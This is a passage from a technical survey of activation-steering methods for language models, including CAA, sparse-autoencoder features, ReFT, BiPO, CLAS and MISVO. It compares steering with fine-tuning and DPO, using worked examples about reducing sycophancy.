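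Researchers also have to decide at which tokens to record activations and at which to change them. Panickssery and colleagues record the activation at a single token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer, while Hiramatsu and colleagues average over every token of the reply. When steering, Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. This steers the whole of a long reply, but it limits how strong the vector can be before the text degrades. They suggest that changing activations at fewer, more carefully chosen tokens might work better.

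Researchers usually find the coefficient by trial and error. They generate replies with many different coefficients, have people or another model score them, and keep the coefficient that scores best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a test of steering methods, uses half of the test instructions to choose the coefficient and the other half to report results. Without this split, a method could score well because one of its many settings happened to suit the test.

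### Directions from averages and probes

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another to get a vector. The method was meant to elicit abilities that prompting does not. Because it uses a single pair of prompts, the vector includes every accidental difference between them. Panickssery and colleagues reported that the method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs.

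A researcher can also train a probe to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as the direction, but this may not improve steering. When Hsu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B with a fixed coefficient, simple averages gave slightly better results on average than either of the two probes they tried.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steers towards truthful answers by changing a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. It trains a probe on each head's output, ranks the heads by how accurately their probes recognise truthful answers, and changes only the top *K*. For a selected head with output *x*, truthful direction θ and standard deviation *s* along that direction, the edit is:

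$$x' = x + \alpha s\theta$$

If one head's values vary by 0.5 and another's by 2, an α of 10 moves the first by 5 and the second by 20. The same coefficient therefore makes a comparable change in heads whose values have different scales.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once, without labelled examples of any behaviour. It encodes each activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

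$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

Here σ is a function that keeps most features at zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and steering adds one of these columns. A language model usually labels the features, and the developer looks for one that matches the target behaviour. Sycophancy may have no matching feature, or several that each cover part of it. Training an SAE also takes a lot of work, and Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, note that ready-made ones exist for only a few model families.

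An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so passing *h* through it changes the model even when the developer changes no feature. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, correct for this by adding back whatever the SAE lost:

$$h' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{Enc}(h) + \alpha v)\big) + \big(h - \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(h))\big)$$

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When α is zero, the two rebuilt versions cancel and *h* is unchanged.

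Hiramatsu and colleagues instead used an SAE to split an ordinary difference-in-means vector into parts. They built a vector pointing from safe replies towards unsafe ones, and trained a small SAE on the differences between individual activations. Some of the resulting parts related to refusing requests, the opposite of what a developer would expect from an "unsafe" vector. Removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

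### Moving a whole distribution

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, so their spread doesn't change. Linear AcT, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced in 2025, is instead meant to turn one distribution of activations into another. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as following the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least total movement.

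For example, suppose one number in the activation has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in sycophantic replies, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in corrections. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the map is:

$$x' = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 4)$$

A value of 8 becomes 3, which is still high for a correction but not unusual. Simply subtracting 3 would leave it at 5, four standard deviations above the mean for corrections. LinEAS, a later related method, learns a scale and a shift for each number and trains the edits at all layers together, so that each edit accounts for the others.

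### Training the edit

With the methods so far, a developer finds a difference between activations and adds it, hoping to change the replies. The developer can instead train the edit on example replies while keeping the model's weights frozen. The simplest version starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the example replies more likely, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning.

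Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a more flexible edit. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, describe its strongest variant, LoReFT, which in the notation used here is:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of *R* are *r* perpendicular directions of length 1, so *Rh* contains the activation's current values along them. The edit replaces these with *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned in training, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Since *Wh* depends on the activation, different inputs get different edits. LoReFT edits activations only at the prompt's tokens, so it affects the reply through later tokens' attention to the prompt.

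BiPO trains a vector on preference pairs. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, which introduced the method, argues that CAA's vectors may not capture the intended behaviour, because the model does not always continue in line with the answer letter that researchers append to the prompt. In one example, a user asks whether to keep a newly discovered gold deposit secret. The researchers appended the letter for keeping the secret and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, but Llama 2 still recommended honesty. The problem seems worst when the chosen answer is unethical. For sycophancy, however, Panickssery and colleagues found that the model typically justified the letter it had been given.

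BiPO avoids the problem by training on complete replies. It uses the DPO loss, but the steered model takes the place of the policy and the unsteered model is the reference. With $\pi_v$ for the model steered by *v*, the loss is:

$$-\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_{target})}{\pi(y_{target})}-d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_{opposite})}{\pi(y_{opposite})}\right)$$

At each training step, the program randomly sets *d* to 1 or −1. When *d* is 1, the program adds the vector, and training adjusts it to favour the target reply. When *d* is −1, the program subtracts the vector, and training adjusts it so that subtracting it favours the opposite reply. The developer can therefore use one vector in both directions, whereas with difference-in-means the developer only assumes that this will work.

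Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that comparing against the unsteered model makes BiPO less effective when the desired reply is very unusual, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their objective, RePS, drops this comparison but gives extra weight to replies to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. It also varies the coefficient during training, which made training more stable. To suppress a concept, RePS removes the vector's direction from the activation instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

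YaPO trains a vector of SAE features with a BiPO-style loss. On Gemma 2 2B, its training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. But on questions about Portuguese-speaking countries, YaPO averaged 41.7%, only slightly better than the 41.0% for CAA, which needs no training.

| Method | Data it needs | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | One pair of prompts | Nothing |
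| CAA | Hundreds of paired answers | Nothing |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Answers labelled true or false | Accuracy of the probes that select heads |
| SAE features | Many unlabelled activations, then labels for the features | Accurate rebuilding from few features |
| Linear AcT | Examples with and without the behaviour | Match between two distributions of activations |
| ReFT | Prompts with example replies | Probability of those replies |
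| BiPO and RePS | Pairs of complete replies | Preference for one reply over the other |

### The Llama 2 experiment of 2023

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, in two Llama 2 chat models already trained with RLHF. These models are old and small by current standards, but later papers still use CAA as a baseline.

For sycophancy, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Anthropic's sets on politics and language processing research. In one question, a Sikh user describes his commitment to selfless service and asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with more. The sycophantic option praises his religion's teachings. So the data mostly concern agreement with a user's opinions or identity rather than with factual mistakes like the one about Sydney.

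The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter. They subtracted the second activation from the first and averaged the differences to get a vector. They added or subtracted this vector while the model answered 50 new multiple-choice questions, and open questions such as whether the assistant believes in the healing power of crystals. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data, either towards sycophancy or against it.

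| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 7B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Multiple choice, 13B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Open questions, 7B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Open questions, 7B fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Open questions, 7B fine-tuned against sycophancy | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

The multiple-choice scores are the average probability of the sycophantic answer. For open questions, GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 10.

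Subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy in every test of the models without fine-tuning. Adding it should have raised sycophancy, but slightly lowered it on multiple-choice questions in both models. The paper describes the steering as consistent for all seven behaviours, but its figures do not support this for sycophancy. On open questions, adding the vector raised sycophancy and subtracting it lowered sycophancy, but all the scores were close to the bottom of the scale. Across 50 questions, the fall in average score from 0.58 to 0.26 is a total of 16 rating points, which a few replies could account for.

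A system prompt telling the 13-billion-parameter model to think for itself and always be truthful lowered its multiple-choice score from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector instead lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.55. The researchers tried only a few prompts and acknowledge that better ones might exist.

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on sycophancy failed to carry over from multiple-choice to open questions. Their evidence is weak for training towards sycophancy, because the fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic option on only 44% of new multiple-choice questions. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the training had not worked even on multiple-choice questions. Training against sycophancy did work on them, with 90% accuracy, but left the score on open questions at 0.58, which looks like a real failure to generalise. However, the researchers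 did not tune the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, so the experiment compares steering with only one untuned fine-tuning setup.

"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" also tested vectors made from the base version of Llama 2 by adding them to the chat model. They had a significant effect there too, especially between layers 10 and 15. The directions must therefore have existed before RLHF, which fits the idea that later training often draws on what the base model already represents.

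### Why a fixed coefficient is a weakness

In the two-dimensional example, a coefficient of −1 turned the activation (4, 2) into (1, 1), a typical correction. But if the model was already going to correct the user and its activation was (1, 2), the same coefficient is too strong and gives (−2, 1), which is unlike any of the recorded replies. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this one of CAA's major limitations, because the behaviour after steering still depends on how strongly it was present before.

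RePS's removal step makes the size of the change depend on the activation:

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot v)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

For *h* = (4, 2) and *v* = (3, 1), the fraction is 14/10, so the software subtracts 1.4*v* and gets (−0.2, 0.6). For *h* = (1, 2), it subtracts only 0.5*v*. Removal goes too far in this example because an average correction contains 0.5*v*. Removing a direction completely therefore may not make the model behave normally.

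Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) learns when to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a small classifier at each layer to distinguish examples of the unwanted behaviour from a control set that steering should leave alone. Its output *g* is a number between 0 and 1, and software uses it to mix the original activation with the steered one:

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

*T* can be any steering method. If *g* is 0.9 for the sycophantic activation (4, 2), the activation moves almost all the way to *T*'s output, ending at (1.3, 1.1). If *g* is 0.1 for (1, 2), that activation barely moves, ending at (0.7, 1.9).

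The control set has to suit the goal. To make a model less toxic, a developer can use ordinary safe text as both the target and the control. If the target is a refusal, the control set should contain ordinary questions, or the model may learn to refuse those too. Nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic, so the classifier learns from averages over whole texts. DSAS then applies it to each token separately, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the classifier's estimates are still well calibrated.

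Hsu and colleagues tested DSAS on 11 tasks and found that it did about as well as a fixed coefficient, or worse. They point out that its classifier learns to detect when steering is appropriate, not how much steering works best. DSAS is also meant for cases where many prompts need no change, and the tests gave it little chance to show this advantage because every prompt in them called for steering.

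Their own method, Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), learns the strength directly. Each layer has a steering vector *v* from a probe and a second, learned vector *c*, which they call a sensing vector. With a learned constant $c_0$, the edit is:

$$h' = h + (c\cdot h + c_0)\,v$$

In the example, *c* = (−1/3, 0) and $c_0$ = 1/3 would work well. The coefficient is then −1 for (4, 2) and 0 for (1, 2), so the software corrects the sycophantic activation and leaves the other unchanged. For most tasks, CLAS used 200 labelled prompts to find the steering vectors and 10 example replies to train the sensing vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, this training took about three minutes, while searching for a single fixed coefficient took 65 minutes.

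The steering strength can also change within one reply. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return three versions of a document in labelled fields. They used CLAS to make the first version negative and the second positive, and to leave the third an exact copy. A fixed coefficient cannot do this because it steers the whole reply in the same direction. But for simple changes of sentiment or style, a fixed coefficient did about as well as CLAS. The largest gains from CLAS came on tasks such as avoiding repetition and reasoning step by step.

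CLAS often worked even with random steering vectors. On Qwen2.5 7B, random directions succeeded 32% of the time with a fixed coefficient and 72% with a learned one, while the probe's directions succeeded 87% of the time with CLAS. The sensing vectors evidently account for much of its success. If a CLAS vector labelled "sycophancy" changes a model's behaviour, that does not prove the label is right.

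### Changing fewer numbers

Feng and colleagues suggest that steering a whole activation vector is too blunt, because some of its numbers help with a task and others hinder it. They tested this on yes-or-no questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which answered 70.5% correctly without steering. Changing all 128 numbers in one attention head's output raised accuracy to 73.7% with the better of two existing methods. Changing just one of those numbers raised it to 74.5%. But that number was the best of about 32 they tried, so part of its small lead may be luck.

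Their method, AUSteer, compares good and bad replies to the same prompts instead of testing each number this way. It counts how often each number is higher for the good reply, selects at most 100 numbers across the model that differ most consistently, and multiplies each by a factor. If a number is higher for the good reply in 90% of pairs and the overall strength is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. An activation of 2 becomes 2.9, while one of 0.1 becomes only 0.145, so the size of the edit again depends on the input.

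This approach should work best when a behaviour depends on a few activation values. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't imply that behaviours do, since a direction can combine small contributions from thousands of values.

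## Where steering and fine-tuning are the same operation, and where they are not

A developer could compute a steering vector against sycophancy, multiply it by a coefficient and save the result in the model's files, so that every copy of the model adds it to its activations at every token. This could be called steering, because it involves no training, or fine-tuning, because it changes the model's weights.

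### A steering vector as a bias

Many layers in a neural network compute *Wx* + *b*, where the bias *b* is a vector of weights that does not depend on the input. The feed-forward block ends with such a layer and adds its output to the residual stream *h*. Adding a steering vector after the block gives:

$$h + (Wx + b) + \alpha v = h + Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

The left side describes a steered model, and the right side describes a model with a different bias. The two models compute the same numbers for every input, so they give every reply the same probability. With the earlier vector (3, 1) and a coefficient of −0.5, the developer would add (−1.5, −0.5) to the bias. Llama models have no bias in this layer, which is the same as a bias of zero, so the developer has to add a bias term.

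The saved vector therefore has the form of a steering vector, but like a fine-tuned change, it affects every reply, even though no training signal produced it. By the definitions used here, it counts as steering when software adds it during generation and as a weight edit once the developer has saved it in the weights, although the computation is identical.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors into one formula:

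$$h_{next} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of each change. The table shows what each method adds to the output of one layer, with a single strength *m*.

| Change | Added to the output | Numbers to store for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and bias | $m(\Delta W x + \Delta b)$ | 16,781,312 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | $m\,BAx$ | 65,536 |
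| Steering vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |

A rank-1 adapter adds a fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. The adapter in the earlier example adds (5, 10, 0) for the input (1, 5, 2), but nothing for (0, 1, 0). A steering vector would add the same vector in both cases. The contextual method of Hsu and colleagues adds $(c\cdot h + c_0)v$, which combines a rank-1 update, $(c\cdot h)v$, with a bias, $c_0v$, that acts as a steering vector.

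### What breaks the identity

A bias acts at every token, including those in the prompt, but Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt. Saving one of those vectors as a bias would also change how the model processes the prompt, and so affect the reply through attention.

A coefficient set at run time can differ between users, but a saved bias is the same for everybody unless the software loads a different one for each request. Swapping biases would not work if the coefficient depends non-linearly on the activation, as in DSAS, because no fixed *W* and *b* can reproduce such an edit within the layer.

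Steering and fine-tuning differ more deeply inside attention. An attention head calculates how much token *i* draws on an earlier token *j* by taking the dot product of a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ and dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is their dimension. A softmax turns these scores into weights. Adding the same vector *c* to every key changes all of token *i*'s scores by the same amount, $q_i\cdot c/\sqrt{d}$. The softmax cancels this change, so attention stays the same. This ignores the rotation by position that many models apply to keys. Adding a constant vector to the queries does redirect attention, but it favours the same earlier tokens whatever the current token is.

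LoRA adapters on the query and key matrices don't have this limit. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, write the resulting change in a score as:

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\big(q_i\cdot\Delta k_j + \Delta q_i\cdot k_j + \Delta q_i\cdot\Delta k_j\big)$$

Both Δ*q* and Δ*k* vary with the token, so the change depends on the pair of tokens. Such an adapter could, for instance, make the word "capital" attend less to "Sydney" without affecting how other words attend to "Sydney". MetaSteer puts low-rank adapters on all four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) to get effects that vary with the context.

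Prompting also changes activations, so researchers can compare it with steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) generate a reply with an instruction in the prompt, run the model on the same reply without the instruction, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference at each token is the instruction's contribution. This contribution would equal an ordinary steering vector if it had the same direction and size at every token.

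The second condition clearly fails. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the difference at layer 16 was large at some tokens of the reply and very small at others. They therefore compute a separate coefficient for each token from its activation, and train this edit to imitate the prompt. The edit still uses a single direction, which they acknowledge does not fit every instruction.

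### Reinforcement learning on biases alone

If a steering vector is a bias, a standard training algorithm can learn it. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze everything else. For Llama 3.1 8B, this adds 131,072 trainable numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's weights.

The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem. Each solution scored 1 if its answer was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy when the training and test problems both came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, or both came from MATH, a harder collection.

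| Problems and model | Before training | All weights | LoRA, rank 4 | Vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 69.4% | 65.3% |
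| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 50.8% |

The vectors achieved most of the improvement, but in five of the eight cases they scored about 5 to 7 points below full training. LoRA usually narrowed that gap, which is expected if some of the change has to depend on the input. On MATH, both small methods beat full training for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of training so few numbers. Poor settings for full training could also explain it, since the researchers tried only a narrow range.

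One study of steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning concludes that this training mainly amplifies reasoning skills the base model already has. The conclusion depends on the study's stated assumption that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), another study of such vectors, describes that view as widespread. Part of the improvement probably comes from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning, because two of the models started with scores close to zero, and a correct answer in the wrong format also scores zero.

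Sinii and colleagues interpreted each vector by finding the tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix pointed in the most similar direction. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the vector at layer 2 matched programming terms and names, the one at layer 17 matched words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 matched "because", "therefore" and "however". These matches are most informative for vectors near the end of the model, because later layers can transform a vector before it affects the output.

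### The same objective, but fewer possible policies

Sinii and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but steering can also pursue the full RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, do this for one prompt at a time. They add a separate vector $u_t$ at each position *t* of the reply, just before the unembedding matrix, and adjust these vectors to maximise:

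$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u}[R(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u\parallel\pi_{ref})$$

The ideal policy is therefore the same as in RLHF, but steering generally cannot reach it. The best steered policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal policy.

One reason is that the vector contains only 4,096 numbers, while Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the vector cannot set each token's logit independently. Another is that the vector depends on the position but not on the words chosen so far. Suppose a reply contains "he" or "she" and later "his" or "her", the reference model picks each at random, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if not. At λ = 1, the ideal policy matches them 73% of the time. A vector that makes "his" more likely after "he" also makes it more likely after "she". It can raise the reward only by favouring the same gender in both places,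 and in this example the KL penalty outweighs the gain, so the best steering vector is zero. A vector at an earlier layer has other limits, because the later layers combine it with the context.

The KL penalty is also hard to optimise, because changing one token changes which tokens come later. Entesari and colleagues replace it with an approximation:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_t^\top F_t\,u_t$$

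The Fisher matrix $F_t$ measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction. The estimated KL divergence is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its reference probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and a vector raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.02, which matches the true KL divergence to two decimal places. If another vector raises both logits by 0.2, no probability changes and the estimate is zero. A penalty on the vector's length could be the same for both vectors.

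The approximation works only for small changes. If the logits move by 2 instead of 0.2, it gives a KL divergence of 2, but the true value is 0.60. Entesari and colleagues also estimate $F_t$ only once, from the unsteered model's replies, and ignore how each token affects the KL divergence at later tokens. They prove that the gradient errors shrink faster than the vectors do, but this proof doesn't guarantee accuracy under strong steering.

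MISVO samples replies to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the steering vectors towards the better ones. After 16 rounds of 16 replies, or 32 rounds of 32, it returns the best of all 256 or 1,024 replies. A test on 100 prompts with a small model, LFM2.5 1.2B, shows how much the penalty matters. AISP, an earlier method, also steers just before the output.

| Method | Reward of the best reply | KL from the reference |
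|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered replies | 8.89 | not measured |
| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering, penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Steering, direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The direct penalty did worse than its approximation on both measures. Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause, though they note that estimates of the penalty's gradient can be very noisy. MISVO's drift is still large. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most about 4.5 by the standard formula, roughly a tenth of MISVO's. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the table's values come from text the unsteered model wrote. However, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for reinforcement learning.

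In the main tests, MISVO beat best-of-*n* with all four models on prompts from a public preference data set, but AISP beat MISVO on Llama 3 8B. On programming problems, MISVO raised the share of unit tests passed from 70.3% to 73.9% with the smallest model and tied with best-of-*n* at 73.3% on Llama 3 8B. The abstract says MISVO had the highest mean reward in six of seven settings, but that includes the tie. In the preference tests, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so they don't show that people would prefer the replies.

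### Does DPO mostly add a direction?

MISVO applies an RLHF objective to steering. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue in the other direction, that preference training with DPO amounts to adding a steering vector. Jafari and colleagues set out the argument and its weak point. It has four steps:

1. At one position in a reply, the logarithm of the preferred token's probability minus that of the rejected token equals $h\cdot(e_+ - e_-)$. Here *h* is the final activation and $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. This is exact, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total.
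2. The most direct way to widen this gap is therefore to move *h* along $e_+ - e_-$. This is exact too.
3. Across the training data, these directions are similar enough to act as one direction, *d*\*.
4. The change to the weights is small enough for its effect on *h* to be roughly linear, and roughly the same for every input.

It follows that the activation after DPO is approximately $h_0 + \alpha d^*$, where $h_0$ is the activation before training.

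Suppose the unembedding rows for "Canberra" and "Sydney" are (2, 1) and (1, 3). The direction is the first minus the second, (1, −2), and an activation of (4, 2) makes the two tokens equally likely. Adding half the direction moves the activation to (4.5, 1), which raises the logit gap from 0 to 2.5 and makes "Canberra" about 12 times as likely as "Sydney". But if another pair in the data has the direction (−1, 2), the two directions cancel out.

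Jafari and colleagues point out that the first step alone does not imply a common direction when the tokens vary, so the third step needs separate evidence. For replies of many tokens, the first step is exact only where the two replies first differ, because after that the model processes different texts.

The fourth step is doubtful even for a single training example. If a matrix *W* with input *x* writes directly into *h*, the gradient of the gap with respect to *W* is $(e_+ - e_-)x^\top$, which gives a rank-1 update rather than a bias. On a new input *x'*, this update adds $e_+ - e_-$ multiplied by *x* · *x'*, so inputs more similar to *x* get a larger shift. The shift resembles a constant vector only to the extent that all inputs have much in common.

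A single vector can do part of what DPO does, since *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* trained vectors with a DPO-style loss and they changed behaviour. Vectors can also come from preference data without training. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) chooses the candidate vector that points most strongly along the average activation of the preferred replies.

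MetaSteer provides some evidence that a fixed vector is not always enough. Jafari and colleagues trained its adapters with DPO on many concepts at once, then measured the average shift in activations for each of 150 concepts in six models. They compared each shift with the CAA vector for the same concept. The two were most similar for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less similar for changes such as how a text frames an argument. A poor match with the CAA vector does not rule out that a different fixed vector would work. An adapter trained on many concepts also cannot rely on one vector for all of them, so the result is weaker evidence about DPO on a single behaviour.

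*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) made a more direct comparison and found that fixed steering vectors could not lower a preference loss as far as an edit that depends on the activation. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed et al.), which steers with preference data, also makes its edits depend on the prompt. The claim that DPO adds a direction is thus a fair first approximation for broad changes of manner, but it leaves out some of what the model learns from preference training.

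### Preference training as changes to features

*The Anatomy of Alignment* mainly examines what preference training changes. Ferrao and colleagues froze instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B and trained an adapter that reads the activation at one layer and decides which SAE features to raise or lower. The SAE's decoder turns these adjustments into a vector, which is added to the activation. For the next linear layer, this is the same as a low-rank weight update that varies with the input, with rank at most the number of features the adapter changes. That number averaged 95 in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

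The adapter was trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. An automated process then labelled features as "alignment" if they concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and as "style" if they concerned formatting, lists and punctuation. The adapter reduced the share of active features related to alignment by 44% in the small model and 54% in the large one, and raised the share related to style by 155% and 256%.

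Ferrao and colleagues switched off one group of adjustments at a time and measured the preference loss (lower is better) to find out which adjustments mattered.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model learns to treat presentation as a substitute for quality. The evidence is strong for the 2B model, where removing the style adjustments undid more than half of the improvement and removing the alignment adjustments undid almost none. In the 9B model, more than half of the improvement remained without either group, so most of what the adapter had learned was neither style nor alignment. The labels also matched human labels imperfectly, with correlations from 0.45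 to 0.76.

It is also unclear how closely the adapter imitates ordinary preference training. With the adapter, the 9B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero, while a fully trained SimPO version scored 77.8%. The adapter reached a lower loss than the SimPO version, but the two had evidently learned different things. The finding about style still fits the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models strongly favoured lists. A developer who hopes general preference data will teach a model to correct mistakes may get better formatting instead.

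### Why stronger control costs quality

When a developer turns up an edit, the model shows more of the target behaviour but eventually writes worse text. Xu and colleagues measured both effects for vectors, LoRA and direct changes to one weight matrix. For each prompt they took two matching answers, one with the target concept and one without, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. With $P_+$ and $P_-$ for the model's probabilities of writing them, the two measures are:

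$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Suppose the model gives the favourable review a probability of 2% and the unfavourable one 8%. Its preference is −1.39 and its utility −2.20. If steering changes the probabilities to 6% and 1%, preference rises to 1.79 and utility falls to −2.59.

The tests used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with concepts including power-seeking and psychopathy. All three kinds of edit gave curves of similar shape. Preference rose roughly linearly at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction.

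Xu and colleagues explain this with the region of activation space that the model normally uses, which they call a manifold. A small step along the concept's direction stays near the manifold, and the later layers still process the activation properly. A large step, like the earlier one with a coefficient of −5, leaves the manifold, and the later layers work less reliably. This harms the text and stops preference from rising further. The same applies to LoRA, because increasing an adapter's strength lengthens the step it adds to each activation.

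Curves based on this idea fitted the data closely, but other explanations could produce the same shape. Utility measures only the probability left for two particular texts, so a model that switched to a third, equally good review would score lower. The experiment scaled one trained edit up and down, so it does not show whether the best-tuned adapter loses more or less quality than the best-tuned vector. Xu and colleagues propose a training objective, SPLIT, that rewards preference and utility together, and report that it improves the balance between them.

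### Turning a vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, try to lessen this drawback by changing only the parts of a model that already contribute to the behaviour. They use a difference-in-means vector to calculate a rank-1 edit for each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, without any training, rather than saving the vector as a bias.

The calculation has three steps. The edit may change a component's output only along the steering vector *v*, which fixes the output direction. Its effect on an input should be proportional to what the component already writes along *v* for that input, which fixes the input direction as $W^\top v$. With $\hat v$ for the vector scaled to length 1 and *o* for the component's original output, these two choices give:

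$$\Delta o = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top \hat v\rVert}\,(\hat v\cdot o)\,\hat v$$

The edit therefore scales the component that the output already has along $\hat v$. If $\hat v$ is (1, 0) and the fraction is −0.5, an output of (2, 3) becomes (1, 3), while (0, 3) stays the same. A steering vector would change both outputs by the same amount.

The last step sets the strength λ for each component from *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's average output:

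$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho a,\,0)}{\rho(1-a)}$$

The developer chooses ρ, which limits the total amount of editing, and *a*, which controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 1 and *a* = 0.3, a component with *g* = 0.1 gets no edit, one with *g* = 0.5 gets λ = 0.29, and one with *g* = −0.5 gets λ = −0.29. If the vector points towards correcting the user, the method strengthens components that usually push that way and weakens those that push against it.

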